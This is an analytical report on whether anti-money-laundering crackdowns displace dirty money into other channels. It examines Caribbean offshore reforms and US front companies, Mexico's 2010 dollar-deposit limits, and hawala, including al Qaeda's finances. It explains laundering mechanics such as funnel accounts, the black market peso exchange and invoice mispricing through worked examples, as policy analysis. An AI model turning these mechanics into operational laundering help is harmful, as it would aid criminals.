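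### Signs that the new businesses were fronts

Colella and colleagues cannot identify individual front companies in their data, so they look for features that growth in front companies should have. They call this evidence "necessarily indirect."

A list based on American anti-laundering criteria names 50 sectors as especially vulnerable, including restaurants, florists, convenience shops, parking garages and used-car dealers. After 2009, these sectors' share of all establishments rose in exposed counties, while the share of remittance firms, lenders and similar financial businesses fell. The economists see the fall as a sign that laundering through finance had become harder.

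The growth also came mainly from new and small businesses. The effect on newly opened establishments was about three times the effect on the total. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees became more common, and new businesses in exposed counties created fewer jobs than new ones elsewhere. According to RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, a summary of the revised paper, the new businesses in exposed counties also had unusually high revenue per employee, which fits the usual idea of a front company much better than small size alone.

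High revenue per employee fits the model less well. In the model, fronts earn ordinary revenue from real customers and use dirty money to pay their costs. High revenue per employee suggests that the owners were instead adding dirty cash to the till, which the draft did not investigate directly. A launderer can do this at a restaurant that has been open for years, so the number of establishments would stay the same and the study would miss the displacement.

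The growth was stronger in areas with more drug trafficking, as would be expected if drug money was behind it. In the more than 600 counties that the US government designates as high-intensity drug-trafficking areas, a unit of exposure was associated with about 0.57 per cent more establishments, compared with 0.26 per cent elsewhere. RFBerlin also reports that the effects weakened with travel distance, which suggests that criminals preferred to run their fronts close to home.

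Colella and colleagues also separated offshore links that ran through China or Hong Kong from other links, and found an effect on businesses about four times as large. They reason that Chinese laundering networks charged less, so criminals in those counties had been sending more money offshore and had more to bring back. The dates are a problem for this explanation. The source for the low fees is a 2019 US drug enforcement report, which describes these networks as having become leaders in the business within the previous few years, but the study's links date from 2004 or earlier and its data end in 2015.

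Property is a second possible destination for the money. The economists used property sales records to calculate the share of purchases in each county made without a mortgage. This share rose more in exposed counties after the reform, which is consistent with criminals buying houses with money they could no longer send to Bermuda.

The property result is harder to interpret than the one for businesses. The share of houses bought with cash can rise because cash buyers bought more or because other people bought fewer. American banks cut back on mortgages after 2008, and many buyers of cheap or repossessed houses were investors with cash. Unless this happened equally in counties with many and few offshore links, some of the rise was unrelated to laundering.

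### The financial crisis, Bermuda and tax

The same difficulty affects the whole study, because the Caribbean reform coincided with the worst United States recession in decades. Offshore links are most common in and around large cities. If business in cities recovered faster than in small towns, exposed counties would have gained establishments after 2009 even if launderers had not changed their methods.

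The study compares counties within a state and controls for earlier income and unemployment, which should remove much of the effect of the recession. The similar paths before 2009 are also reassuring, though they can't rule out a difference that began with the recovery.

The draft's appendix contains a stricter test that allows different paths for counties with different population densities and for urban and rural counties. The table gives Colella and colleagues' figures for the percentage difference per unit of exposure, compared with 2008.

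| Year | Links, main estimate | Links, with density and urban controls | Businesses, main estimate | Businesses, with density and urban controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −0.33 | 1.77 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| 2007 | 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2009 | −0.65 | −0.84 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 2011 | −1.74 | −2.50 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 2013 | −3.98 | −5.69 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2015 | −5.04 | −5.76 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

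Colella and colleagues describe their main results as stable across these specifications. The direction does not change, but the extra controls make the effect on businesses about 40 per cent smaller from 2011 onwards and only marginally significant by 2015. A good part of the growth in the main estimate therefore seems to reflect differences between cities and other places.

The extra controls also change the results for links. Exposed counties were already losing links between 2005 and 2008, before the tightening. If that decline had continued at its average pace, it would account for about 4.1 of the 5.8 percentage points lost by 2015. This is a rough calculation, and the decline had slowed by 2008 before it picked up again, so the reform may well have had an effect. But the size of that effect is less certain, and the elasticity depends on it.

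Another weakness is that, although the study covers seven jurisdictions, about 85 per cent of the American links ran to Bermuda. If the links had been spread more evenly, the economists could have checked whether businesses multiplied in each group of counties just after its own offshore centre tightened. As it is, anything else that affected Americans with money in Bermuda around 2009 could have produced the same result.

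The economists also tested links to other offshore centres, such as the Cook Islands, Panama and Jersey, which had no comparable reform in those years. Adding these links barely changed the results, and the links alone did not predict the pattern. However, the data contain only 4,162 links between these places and American addresses, most of them involving the Cook Islands, so the estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence.

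If tax rules tightened at the same time, some Americans who had used these islands to avoid tax may have brought lawful money home. Colella and colleagues tested for this by looking at listed companies, and found that exposure had no effect on how much property and equipment they owned. In the CU Boulder article, Peri argues that stricter tax enforcement may reduce investment at home because firms can no longer save on tax, whereas stricter anti-laundering controls push criminals to look for domestic alternatives.

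This is a good answer for multinational companies but a weaker one for individuals. A restaurant owner who had been hiding untaxed income in Bermuda might bring the money back and open a second restaurant. The new restaurant would be a small, cash-intensive business in an exposed county, but it would not be laundering drug money. The stronger effect in drug-trafficking areas counts against tax as the main explanation, since tax evaders had no obvious reason to open more businesses there.

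American rules may explain another part of the growth. In research that Colella and colleagues summarise, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume studied a 2012 tightening of US anti-money-laundering controls, which raised banks' compliance costs more in drug-trafficking counties than elsewhere. Large banks gained market share in those counties, and the number of small businesses rose. Tighter controls can therefore increase the number of small businesses by changing which banks serve an area, even if nobody opens a front company. The 2012 rules can't explain why businesses in counties with Caribbean links were already growing in 2009 and 2010, but they might have added to the growth in later years.

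The evidence for some displacement into front companies is fairly good. A recovery in the cities would not by itself explain why the growth favoured florists and used-car dealers, or why it was about twice as strong in drug-trafficking areas. The size of the effect is much less certain, and attempts to express it in dollars add new problems.

### Seven billion dollars or fourteen

Colella and colleagues start their estimate with a county that has average exposure (0.62) and an average number of establishments (2,557). The reform cut that county's links by 1.56 per cent. Each 1 per cent drop in links added about five businesses, so the county gained eight. They valued each business at $295,000 in 2023 dollars, based on the median price of businesses sold in the United States in 2017. The total is about $2.4 million for the average county and about $7 billion for the country.

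RFBerlin gives much higher figures for the revised paper, about 47,000 additional businesses worth $14 billion. The increase comes from the number of businesses, since the value per business is almost unchanged at just under $300,000. The draft's eight additional businesses per county, across 3,080 counties, come to fewer than 25,000.

The most likely explanation is that the later estimate used a different level of exposure. The counties in the draft had about 7.9 million establishments, and 0.6 per cent of that is about 47,000. But 0.6 per cent is the effect of one standard deviation of exposure, while a county of average exposure gained only about 0.3 per cent. If the later estimate applies the larger percentage to the whole country, the total has doubled even though the reform's effect on a given county is no greater.

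That doesn't make the lower figure right. The most exposed counties also tend to have the most businesses, so multiplying average exposure by the average number of businesses understates the national total implied by the draft's own estimates. Adding up the effect county by county would be better, and would also show how much of the total came from a few large cities, where the recovery from the recession is hardest to separate from the reform.

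Both estimates treat every additional business as a front. The model's lower bound is weaker, because it applies to the percentage rise in fronts rather than their number. If 2 per cent of a county's businesses were fronts, a 0.6 per cent rise in fronts would account for only one in fifty of the additional businesses. The others could be legitimate, and Colella and colleagues accept that the number of legitimate firms might also rise because local people have more income to spend.

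The price of a business is also a poor measure of how much money goes through it. A car wash worth $295,000 might launder twice that in a year, or a tenth. A 2025 release from the Università della Svizzera italiana, where Colella teaches, puts the $14 billion at about 10 per cent of the annual American market for illegal drugs. That percentage compares the value of businesses built up over several years with a single year's drug sales, and readers could easily mistake it for the share of all drug money that moved into fronts.

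Calculating a displaced share also requires knowing how much money left the islands, but the leaked records list connections without their value. One link might be a trust with $50 million in it and another a company that has never had a bank account. The number of new businesses also far exceeds the number of lost links. In the draft's average county, which had 12 links, the reform removed about a fifth of one link and added eight businesses, or roughly 40 businesses for every link lost. The leaks cover only some of the firms that set up offshore companies, so each recorded link may represent many unrecorded ones. If it doesn't, most of the new businesses must have had another cause.

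The study offers reasonable evidence that some of the money returned home, but none on whether most of it did. The published effects on links and businesses could look the same whether launderers moved a tenth of the money into front companies and property or nearly all of it. In the CU Boulder article, Peri compares targeting one channel to "squeezing a balloon", which would imply a displaced share of 100 per cent, because a squeezed balloon keeps all its air.

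### Trade, criminal networks and British property

Other reforms have affected neighbouring channels differently. In *No Country for Dirty Money*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny compared countries before and after their FATF evaluations, which took place at different times. They found that stronger controls reduced trade between countries by 4 per cent, mostly in goods suited to trade-based laundering. If tighter bank controls pushed launderers into trade, as FATF argued in 2006, one would expect trade in those goods to rise.

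The two findings are compatible if the stricter rules also affected trade itself. FATF's evaluations cover far more than banks, and a trader who invoices for imaginary goods usually needs a bank to receive the payment. The decline was smaller when trading partners' rules became more alike, so the cost to honest traders of dealing with different sets of rules may have caused part of it.

Lee and colleagues also found that the evaluations increased the detection of laundering cases by 37 per cent but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. This gives some support to the Caribbean model's assumption that the amount of dirty money is fixed. If the crimes continue at the same rate, their proceeds still have to go somewhere, even if they no longer go through trade.

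*The effect of anti-money laundering policies* (2022), a Dutch study by Gerbrands and colleagues, combined records of who owned and worked for which companies with financial ties, criminal records and police data. This gave a closer view of the people involved than counts of businesses and trade figures, which contain no information about them. The researchers grouped the people and companies into networks, followed each network over time, and compared launderers with other criminals and with people who had no criminal record.

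After the European Union announced its fourth anti-laundering directive in 2015, launderers' networks made significantly more use of foreigners and corporate structures. Individual launderers also moved closer to the centre of criminal groups, with fewer steps separating them from the other members. This looks like adaptation by people who had a reason to put more distance between themselves and their money. These data on known offenders support the idea behind the Caribbean study, that launderers turn to companies when controls tighten.

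However, the Dutch networks don't show how much money moved, and a launderer who adds a company to a chain may still be using the same bank accounts. In that case, the company makes an existing channel safer rather than replacing it. The police data also cover only launderers known to the police, and more skilful ones may have responded differently.

Britain also tightened the rules on property. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government required offshore companies that owned property in the country to name their real owners in a public register. In *The End of Londongrad*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) found that purchases by companies from tax havens fell relative to purchases by companies from other foreign jurisdictions. The result held when they left out the havens that Russians favoured, so sanctions on Russians probably don't explain it.

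Collin and colleagues did not find strong evidence of effects on prices or of substitution. That is encouraging, because an anonymous owner could seemingly replace an offshore company easily with a nominee or a company registered elsewhere. However, the British records would not show an official who hid a bribe in a flat abroad instead of one in London.

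## Mexico's 2010 limits on dollar deposits and the shift to cash and trade

In June 2010 Mexico's finance ministry limited how much dollar cash the country's banks could accept, because drug traffickers were using the banks to deposit the proceeds of their American sales. US and Mexican officials knew roughly which route they were closing and watched for the money to reappear. As a result, there is more evidence about which channels the money moved to than there is for Colombia, although much of it comes from bankers and investigators who had been told what to look for.

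### The route before 2010

Mexican cartels earn dollar notes in American cities and need much of the money in pesos at home. FinCEN's *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2012) describes how they used to move it. Smugglers took the notes to Mexico in bulk, and the traffickers' associates deposited them in Mexican financial institutions. These institutions wired money to their own accounts at American banks and shipped their surplus dollar notes back to the United States. By then the drug money was mixed with dollars from tourists and border trade.

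Carrying the cash south is known as bulk cash smuggling, because the smugglers hide it instead of declaring it at the border. The Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control, in *The Buck Stops Here* (2013), called this the most widely used way of moving illegal proceeds across the south-west border. It also cited an estimate by John Cassara, a former Treasury agent, that officers seized 25 cents of every $100 smuggled south. On that estimate, stopping the cash at Mexican banks looked more promising than searching for it on the road.

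### The limits

FinCEN's *Newly Released Mexican Regulations Imposing Restrictions on Mexican Banks* (2010) sets out how much dollar cash a bank could accept.

| Who brought the dollars | Limit |
|---|---|
| Individual with an account | $4,000 a month |
| Individual without an account | $300 a day and $1,500 a month (foreigners had only the monthly limit) |
| Company with an account, in a tourist area, within 20 miles of the US border or in the two Baja California states | $7,000 a month |
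| Any other company with an account | Nothing |
| Company without an account | Nothing |

The rules for individuals took effect within days and those for companies in mid-September. On 9 September the authorities extended similar limits to exchange houses and brokerages, which would otherwise have been easy substitutes. The limits covered only notes and coins, so a company could still receive a million dollars by wire.

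At least one American bank tightened its own rules in response. In its *Foreign Cash Limit Letter* (2010), International Bank of Commerce told foreign customers that from 14 September they could deposit up to $5,000 in cash a month. Anyone who wanted to deposit more had to explain the source of the cash to an account officer, who might refuse the deposit.

In June 2010, FinCEN expected some people to take their dollars directly to American banks, and it warned that criminals might launder more money inside the United States, send goods to Mexico instead of cash, or move the cash through third countries. It listed so many possible channels that at least one would probably have grown even without Mexico's limits.

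### The fall in banknotes

Mexican banks' exports of dollar cash fell by 63 per cent, from an average of $2.7 billion per quarter in 2009 to $990 million per quarter in 2012, according to figures from Mexico's bank regulator in FinCEN's *Supplement on U.S. Currency Restrictions on Banks in Mexico* (2013).

The US State Department's *International Narcotics Control Strategy Report* of March 2014, in a passage reproduced by Drug Policy Facts, put the reduction at about 70 per cent, or $10 billion, which implies a starting point of more than $14 billion. The State Department may have used an earlier baseline year, or counted exchange houses as well as banks.

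Neither figure separates drug money from legal business income. The US Treasury's 2015 *National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* found no reliable estimate of what Mexican traffickers earned, with figures ranging from $6 billion to $39 billion. If they earned $6 billion, the annual fall of $6.8 billion in banknote exports was more than their entire income, so some of the missing notes must have come from legal sources. If they earned $39 billion, the fall was about a sixth of their income, and all of it could have been drug money.

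### Cash carried back through San Diego

Traffickers who already had dollars in Mexico could carry them back north and deposit them in American banks. The Associated Press looked for signs of this in US customs declarations and published its figures in *As Mexico cracks down, drug money comes to U.S.* (2014), which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two rows.

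| Cash declared on arrival from Mexico | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All ports of entry | $3.15 billion | $3.73 billion |
| Otay Mesa crossing, San Diego | $0.01 billion | $1.78 billion |
| All other ports of entry | $3.14 billion | $1.95 billion |

Declared cash at Otay Mesa had already reached $1.17 billion by 2011. Such a sudden increase is hard to explain without the Mexican limits. But declarations at other ports fell by about $1.2 billion between 2009 and 2013, so as much as two-thirds of the growth at Otay Mesa could be cash that had shifted from those ports.

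The total for all ports rose by only $0.58 billion, or about 8 per cent of the annual fall in the banks' exports. But in the first eight months of 2014, travellers and firms declared $3.96 billion. At that pace, the total for the year would be about $2.8 billion higher than in 2009, an increase equal to 41 per cent of the fall. Both percentages include legally earned dollars, so neither measures the share of drug money that was displaced. For example, a border pharmacy that took in $20,000 a month could deposit only $7,000 of it in Mexico, and might well have taken the rest to San Diego.

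The declarations also missed a lot of cash. Mexican banks exported about $10.8 billion in notes in 2009, more than three times the total declared on arrival from Mexico, so most of those notes either entered the United States without a declaration or went elsewhere. Armoured-car companies did not have to declare certain deliveries to American banks. In 2013 the Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control warned that a significant amount of drug money was entering the United States this way, with nothing known about its source. The following year FinCEN ordered armoured-car companies to report all such cash at the San Ysidro and Otay Mesa crossings in San Diego.

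Baja Distributors, which imported Mexican snacks and had a small, nearly empty warehouse outside San Diego, declared $17.2 million in cash on 274 trips through San Ysidro between April 2012 and September 2013, or about $63,000 every other day. It wired money back to Mexico from American accounts. A US investigator found this suspicious, partly because an importer of Mexican snacks had no obvious reason to bring dollars out of Mexico. The founder's lawyer said his client had been running a currency exchange and had neglected to get a licence. Prosecutors dropped the laundering charges without proving that the cash was drug money, and the founder and two colleagues pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed business.

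The extra border crossing could also help a launderer. In 2012 FinCEN reported that more customers were showing bank staff completed customs declarations to make large deposits look legitimate. A declaration proves only that someone declared the cash, and FinCEN told banks to disregard the form when deciding whether a transaction was suspicious.

### Funnel accounts

Other drug dollars could stay in the United States and go into funnel accounts. A funnel account receives cash deposits in one area, often just below the reporting threshold, and the money is withdrawn in another area soon afterwards. FinCEN's *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014) gives the example of a produce company in southern California whose account receives cash in Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis. The depositors may be students or unemployed people who know nothing about the business.

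With a funnel account, traffickers don't need a courier to drive the cash across the country. In 2012 FinCEN had information suggesting that southern California had become a focal point for withdrawals. By 2014 it was reporting that traffickers also used these accounts to buy goods. A produce company, for instance, might wire money to a textile manufacturer in China or write cheques to a leather-goods business. Some account holders gave the traffickers signed blank cheques, and the traffickers filled in the payee and the amount.

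### The black market peso exchange

Traffickers can move value to Mexico as goods while the dollars stay in the United States. In October 2014, Jennifer Shasky Calvery, then FinCEN's director, explained one version of this, the black market peso exchange, to Mexican bankers (Shasky Calvery, *Mexican Bankers Association AML/CFT Seminar*). A broker matches a trafficker who has dollars in the United States with a Mexican business that needs dollars to buy American goods.

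Suppose a trafficker has $100,000 in cash in Los Angeles, and a shop owner in Mexico wants to buy $100,000 worth of clothes from a Los Angeles wholesaler. The bank rate is 13 pesos to the dollar.

1. The trafficker gives the cash to the broker's courier, and the broker promises him 1.17 million pesos in Mexico.
2. The broker offers the shop owner the dollars for 1.26 million pesos, which is less than the 1.3 million a bank would charge.
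3. The courier delivers the cash to the wholesaler as payment for the clothes.
4. The wholesaler ships the clothes to Mexico, and the shop owner sells them for pesos.
5. The shop owner pays the broker 1.26 million pesos. The broker gives the trafficker 1.17 million and keeps 90,000.

The trafficker has given up 10 per cent of his money, about 7 per cent to the broker and 3 per cent to the shop owner as a discount. These prices are invented, but they show why an otherwise honest importer might take part. Only the clothes crossed the border, so the trafficker avoided both the smuggling risk and an international wire. If the broker uses a funnel account, the courier instead deposits the cash in a bank, and the broker pays the wholesaler by wire or cheque.

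In September 2014 about 1,000 officers searched businesses in the Los Angeles Fashion District suspected of using this method. They seized more than $90 million in cash. FinCEN then lowered the cash-reporting threshold for businesses in the district from $10,000 to $3,000.

InSight Crime's *Latin America Weak Points in Fighting Money Laundering* cites the Fashion District as an example of criminal groups turning from cash to goods after the 2010 limits. The limits may well have made goods more attractive, but according to the Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control, traffickers had long used the peso exchange to pay Colombian suppliers. The caucus traces the exchange to a time of high tariffs.

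Reports from Mexico suggest that this kind of trade increased, whereas the study by Lee and colleagues found a decrease. Mexico's limits did not apply to ordinary trade payments, so an importer could use the peso exchange without his bank becoming stricter.

### False invoices and the limits of customs checks

The wholesaler's invoice in the example is accurate. The Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control gives an example of false pricing in which a seller ships goods worth $500,000 with an invoice for $200,000. The buyer pays $200,000 and receives an extra $300,000 in value.

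A cartel could use mispriced invoices to move drug money to Mexico. A company it controls in Los Angeles buys $500,000 of electronics with drug money, ships them to an associate in Mexico and invoices him for $200,000. The associate sells the electronics for $500,000, pays the invoice and keeps $300,000. If the goods travel north instead, a Mexican seller ships $100,000 of goods to the cartel's American company, bills it for $200,000 and receives the extra $100,000 as an apparently ordinary business payment.

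Customs officers can check whether the goods in a container match the paperwork. In the peso exchange, the goods and paperwork may match, because the only thing wrong is where the payment came from. To detect the laundering, an officer would have to connect the container with cash the wholesaler received several days earlier.

False prices should be easier to find. By 2013 the United States had set up Trade Transparency Units with nine other countries to share customs data and look for goods with unusual values. Comparing two countries' records can expose a trader who declares a different price on each side of the border, but it is less useful when both sides have the same false invoice. Investigators then need to know what the goods are worth, which is easier for a tonne of copper than for a mixed load of fashionable clothes.

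Staffing was another difficulty. The number of US Border Patrol agents on the south-west border nearly doubled between 2004 and 2013, but the number of customs inspectors rose by only about 12 per cent.

The Senate Caucus reported that some experts considered trade-based laundering the largest laundering method in the United States, but that nobody had studied it systematically. There was therefore no reliable 2009 figure to compare with later years. The Caucus cited an estimate by Global Financial Integrity, a research and advocacy group, that false pricing had moved $643 billion out of Mexico between 1970 and 2010, but the cartels were trying to bring their American earnings into the country. The group also found that illicit outflows had been rising for decades, so further growth after 2010 could easily be mistaken for displacement.

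### How much the evidence supports

The evidence that the limits sent dollar cash north is strong, but the evidence that most of it was drug money is much weaker.

Part of the apparent growth in funnel accounts may reflect closer attention from bank staff. In 2010 FinCEN told banks which changes to expect and asked them to write "MX Restriction" on any suspicious activity report that seemed connected to the limits. Banks then reported some of those changes. Their staff also had to guess why a customer was behaving differently. In 2014 FinCEN wrote cautiously that the restrictions "may have led" criminals to use additional schemes.

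There was no control group either, because the limits applied throughout Mexico. Other policies also changed around the same time. US customs had resumed its searches of outbound traffic in March 2009. Mexico's wider anti-laundering law took effect in July 2013, according to the *Country Report on Terrorism 2013*. Researchers might have learned something by comparing Mexican companies near the border, which could deposit $7,000 a month, with companies inland, which could deposit nothing. FinCEN's advisories contain no such comparison.

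Traffickers may also have stored some of their cash in Mexico, where none of these figures would capture it.

### Whether the limits worked

Supporters can argue that the limits made laundering more cumbersome. Before 2010, a trafficker could smuggle cash south and deposit it there. Afterwards, he might have to smuggle it south, carry it north again, deposit it in an American bank and wire it back to Mexico. He has to pay and trust people at each step, and the later steps leave records in the United States. The investigator in the Baja Distributors case, for example, noticed the company while reading customs declarations.

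But US border inspectors had little power to stop declared cash, and prosecutors found laundering charges difficult to prove. Investigators told the Associated Press that moving money back and forth across the border made it harder for either country to trace. If the new routes were a serious burden, brokers should have been able to charge higher fees. FinCEN's advisories give no fee figures, so the cost to the cartels is unknown.

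The harm to honest businesses is easier to see. A limit of $7,000 a month is about $230 a day, and a busy restaurant near the border could take in more than that at lunch. The government later raised the limit to $14,000, and in September 2014 President Enrique Peña Nieto announced that some companies could exceed it. According to Fox News' *War against drug money entering U.S. from Mexico takes a turn* (2014), he said the limit had only hurt honest businesses.

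A company in a border or tourist area qualified only if it had operated for at least three years, justified its need for dollar cash, and provided two years of financial statements and tax returns. The *Country Report on Terrorism 2014* notes that the limit for individuals did not change. Some US officials worried that cartels would go back to depositing sacks of cash in Mexican banks.

Few businesses used the new exemption, according to a State Department report that InSight Crime summarises. Perhaps most honest companies had never needed to deposit more than $14,000, which would weaken Peña Nieto's case. But they may also have found the paperwork too demanding, or already made arrangements with American banks. The low uptake also makes the relaxation a poor test of displacement. If the limits had pushed money through San Diego, removing them should have brought some of it back to Mexican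 banks, but most depositors still faced the limits.

The limits clearly inconvenienced some honest businesses, but they may also have hurt traffickers. The available figures measure the movement of banknotes much better than they measure either group's losses.

### Cash and trade on the route today

The basic limits remain $4,000 a month for individuals and $14,000 for businesses in border or tourist areas, with some exemptions. Smugglers still take drug cash south, and some of it returns to the United States. FinCEN's *Alert on Bulk Cash Smuggling and Repatriation by Mexico-Based Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2025) describes smugglers delivering dollars to complicit businesses in Mexico near the border, which declare the money as their own revenue. Armoured-car companies bring it into the United States by road or air, sometimes through Canada. The businesses can then wire the money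 to Mexico or spend it on clothing, electronics or produce for resale.

This is very close to what FinCEN described in 2012, despite the tighter reporting rules for armoured cars. In February 2025 FinCEN fined the armoured-car company Brink's $37 million for violations that included large cash shipments across the south-west border for high-risk customers. One of these customers was a Mexican currency exchanger that later pleaded guilty to breaking US anti-laundering law.

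The amount of money on the route is uncertain. FinCEN's 2025 alert gives a law-enforcement estimate, based on seizures, that smugglers may take at least hundreds of thousands of dollars into Mexico each day. Even $900,000 a day would be about $330 million a year. In 2014 the State Department cited an estimate, which the Mexican government disputed, that traffickers sent between $19 billion and $29 billion a year from the United States to Mexico. The seizure-based figure is a minimum, but the gap shows that the authorities can directly observe little of the suspected flow.

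The US Treasury's 2026 assessment also finds that bulk cash smuggling remains popular and that criminals still use funnel accounts. Chinese laundering networks have since taken over much of the business of moving drug money. Professional launderers tend to choose large national banks so that couriers can deposit cash almost anywhere. Each deposit may look ordinary to a local branch, and the pattern usually becomes visible only after the money is gone. In one case, prosecutors alleged that a Florida bank employee took bribes to issue dozens of debit cards for shell-company accounts. A laundering network then used the accounts to withdraw millions of dollars in drug money from cash machines in Colombia.

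Trade now gives Mexican criminal groups a source of income as well as a way to move money. The US Treasury identifies fuel theft and crude-oil smuggling as their largest source of revenue apart from drugs. Brokers sell stolen Mexican crude, often labelled as waste oil, to small American importers, and the profits go back to Mexico. An increase in suspicious trade across the US-Mexico border may therefore come from stolen oil, even if no drug money has moved out of another channel.

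## Hawala and the pressure on banks and remittance firms

Hawala brokers match payments in two countries, much like the broker in the peso exchange. Since September 2001, people have often claimed that tighter bank rules push terrorist and criminal money to these brokers. Testing that claim requires understanding how the brokers pay each other, because many do so through banks.

### A transfer in each direction

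Suppose a taxi driver in New York wants to send $1,000 to his mother in Lahore, and a shop owner in Lahore wants to send $800 to his daughter, who is studying in New York. The exchange rate is 100 rupees to the dollar. (All these figures are invented.)

1. The driver gives a New York broker $1,000 and a $10 fee, and receives a code.
2. The broker messages his partner in Lahore with the mother's name, her phone number and the code.
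3. The mother tells the Lahore broker the code, and he gives her 100,000 rupees from his own cash. The New York broker now owes him $1,000.
4. The shop owner gives the Lahore broker 80,000 rupees and a small fee.
5. The New York broker gives the daughter $800 from his own cash, and his debt falls to $200.

Hawala can get money to families in two countries without any of it crossing a border. FATF's 2013 report on hawala found that a transfer can take a few hours and rarely takes more than two days, because the broker who pays the recipient doesn't wait for his partner's money.

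Traffickers use the same system with larger sums and fewer names. In the British and Dutch cases that FATF describes, a "controller" sends a collector to pick up the cash. The collector first passes on the serial number of a banknote he holds, and the trafficker's courier hands over the cash only to someone who shows that note. The courier usually keeps the note as a receipt.

The controller can profit from the exchange rate. In a Dutch example, a broker buys £100,000 in cash from a criminal in Britain for €105,000, payable to the criminal's contact in the Netherlands. The broker then sells the pounds to another broker in Britain for €110,000 and keeps the €5,000 difference. The criminal gets about 4.5 per cent less than the second broker paid for the pounds.

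### How the brokers settle

Two brokers' accounts rarely balance this neatly. Suppose over a month the New York broker takes in $300,000 for Lahore, while the Lahore broker takes in $80,000 for New York. The New York broker then owes $220,000, and the Lahore broker may be running out of rupees.

He can wire the money to his partner's bank account or send a courier with cash. He can ship $220,000 of goods to Lahore, or hide the payment in a false invoice, as in trade-based laundering. He can also pay a bill his partner owes an American supplier. If a broker in Dubai owes him $220,000, he can tell that broker to pay the partner in Lahore.

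About 80 per cent of the countries that answered FATF's question said that brokers most commonly set transfers off against each other without moving funds, and 68 per cent reported settlement in goods or other value. But most regulated brokers use banks to pay what they still owe. In Sweden, brokers sent the difference abroad in a monthly lump sum through a Swedish bank. Some brokers in Belgium wired their clients' pooled money to accounts in Dubai.

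Hawala is therefore only partly independent of the other channels. If banks start to question lump-sum transfers to Dubai, they make hawala more expensive too. Stricter bank checks may push customers towards hawala brokers, but also make it harder for the brokers to serve them.

Settlement through banks also distorts the displaced share. Suppose the customers in the example used to send their $380,000 a month by bank, and new checks drive all of them to the brokers. The banks still carry the $220,000 settlement payment, so their recorded flow falls by only $160,000. Dividing the $380,000 that hawala gained by this fall gives a displaced share of nearly 240 per cent, although the true figure is 100 per cent. To correct this, a researcher would have to remove the brokers' own transfers from the bank data, but the brokers have good reasons to make them look like ordinary business.

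A hawala transfer can bring criminal cash into a bank. FATF gives the example of a customer in Iran who asks a money exchanger to send £18,000 to his daughter's bank account in Britain. A controller who has collected a trafficker's cash in Britain can pay it into her account. The trafficker receives his money elsewhere, and the daughter may not know where hers came from.

### Al Qaeda before and after September 2001

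Basile (2004), in *Going to the Source*, argued that al Qaeda would probably withstand the campaign against its finances, partly because it could fall back on hawala and poorly regulated Islamic banks. If he was right, al Qaeda probably relied more on hawala as governments tightened controls on banks after the September 11 attacks.

According to *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money*, by the staff of the 9/11 Commission, al Qaeda already moved much of its money by hawala before the September 2001 attacks. It had little choice after its leaders settled in Afghanistan in 1996, because the banks there were antiquated and unreliable. Hawala became especially important after August 1998, when al Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa and governments began to watch the formal financial system more closely.

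The shift in 1998 is fairly good evidence of displacement, because the staff give a specific reason for it and name the channel that gained. But it came three years before the crackdown that is usually said to have caused displacement, and the lack of decent Afghan banks would have favoured hawala anyway.

After September 2001, al Qaeda seems to have moved its money out of hawala. The group had used about a dozen trusted brokers, but the authorities detained several of the main ones and found the names of others in seized records. The staff concluded that the old network had been "largely destroyed". Al Qaeda probably found some new brokers, but it gave large sums to couriers or had senior members carry the cash. Couriers were slower, and trusted ones were so scarce that money for operatives in distant places arrived late.

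Al Qaeda's operatives in the West used ordinary banks. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* estimates that the September 2001 attacks cost between $400,000 and $500,000, and that roughly $300,000 of this passed through US bank accounts. Using banks was less risky for unknown operatives than for al Qaeda's leaders.

It is hard to tell how much the slower channel hurt al Qaeda. Analysts tentatively estimated that its annual budget fell from about $30 million to a few million, but the group had also stopped running large training camps and paying the Taliban $10 million to $20 million a year. The staff believed that it could still pay for attacks with relative ease. The Bali bombings of 2002 cost about $20,000, which one courier could easily carry in cash.

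There is less evidence about other criminals. In FATF's 2013 survey, 24 of 28 countries considered hawala vulnerable to money laundering, but very few mentioned any convictions, and some admitted they had no data to support their view. A few worried that stricter checks at banks were making unregulated brokers more attractive. FATF thought this possible but did not measure it. For its later study, *Professional Money Laundering*, FATF looked for links with terrorist financing but received too little material for a separate section.

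### The closure of al-Barakaat

On 7 November 2001 federal agents raided eight American offices of al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer network with more than 180 offices in 40 countries. Somalia had no working banks, and the United Nations used al-Barakaat as its main way of sending relief money there. US Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill called the network's offices "the quartermasters of terror" and later estimated that $25 million a year went from it to terrorist operations.

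The 9/11 Commission's *Al-Barakaat Case Study* gives reasons to doubt this. When FBI agents examined the network's records in the United Arab Emirates, they found total profits of only about $700,000 a year. They found no direct evidence that al-Barakaat had funded al Qaeda or al-Itihaad al-Islamiya (AIAI), a Somali militant group that American intelligence had linked to it. Analysts at the Treasury's sanctions office strongly disagreed and said their intelligence was solid, but the agencies concerned later dropped the sources behind much of it because they suspected fabrication.

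Al-Barakaat's American agents deposited their customers' cash in local banks and wired it in bulk to the United Arab Emirates. The Commission's staff explain that al-Barakaat wasn't a hawala, though many people called it one, because a pure hawala settles without such transfers. The raids therefore closed a channel that American banks could partly see. A bank in Minneapolis had been reporting al-Barakaat's transfers as suspicious since 1996.

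The closure affected families and militants differently. The United Nations estimated that the freeze halved remittances to Somalia. AIAI came under some financial pressure but quickly found other ways to raise and move money, as the CIA had predicted. Nobody analysed whether AIAI was short of money because it had lost a supporter or because Somalia had lost its largest money-transfer firm. The Commission's staff found no evidence that the closure hurt al Qaeda financially.

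The UN's figure is the strongest sign that many Somalis could not immediately switch to another channel, although it doesn't show how long the fall lasted. Minneapolis had two other main Somali remittance firms in the late 1990s, and some customers may have gone to them. Al-Barakaat moved to new premises in Dubai and Somalia and changed its name.

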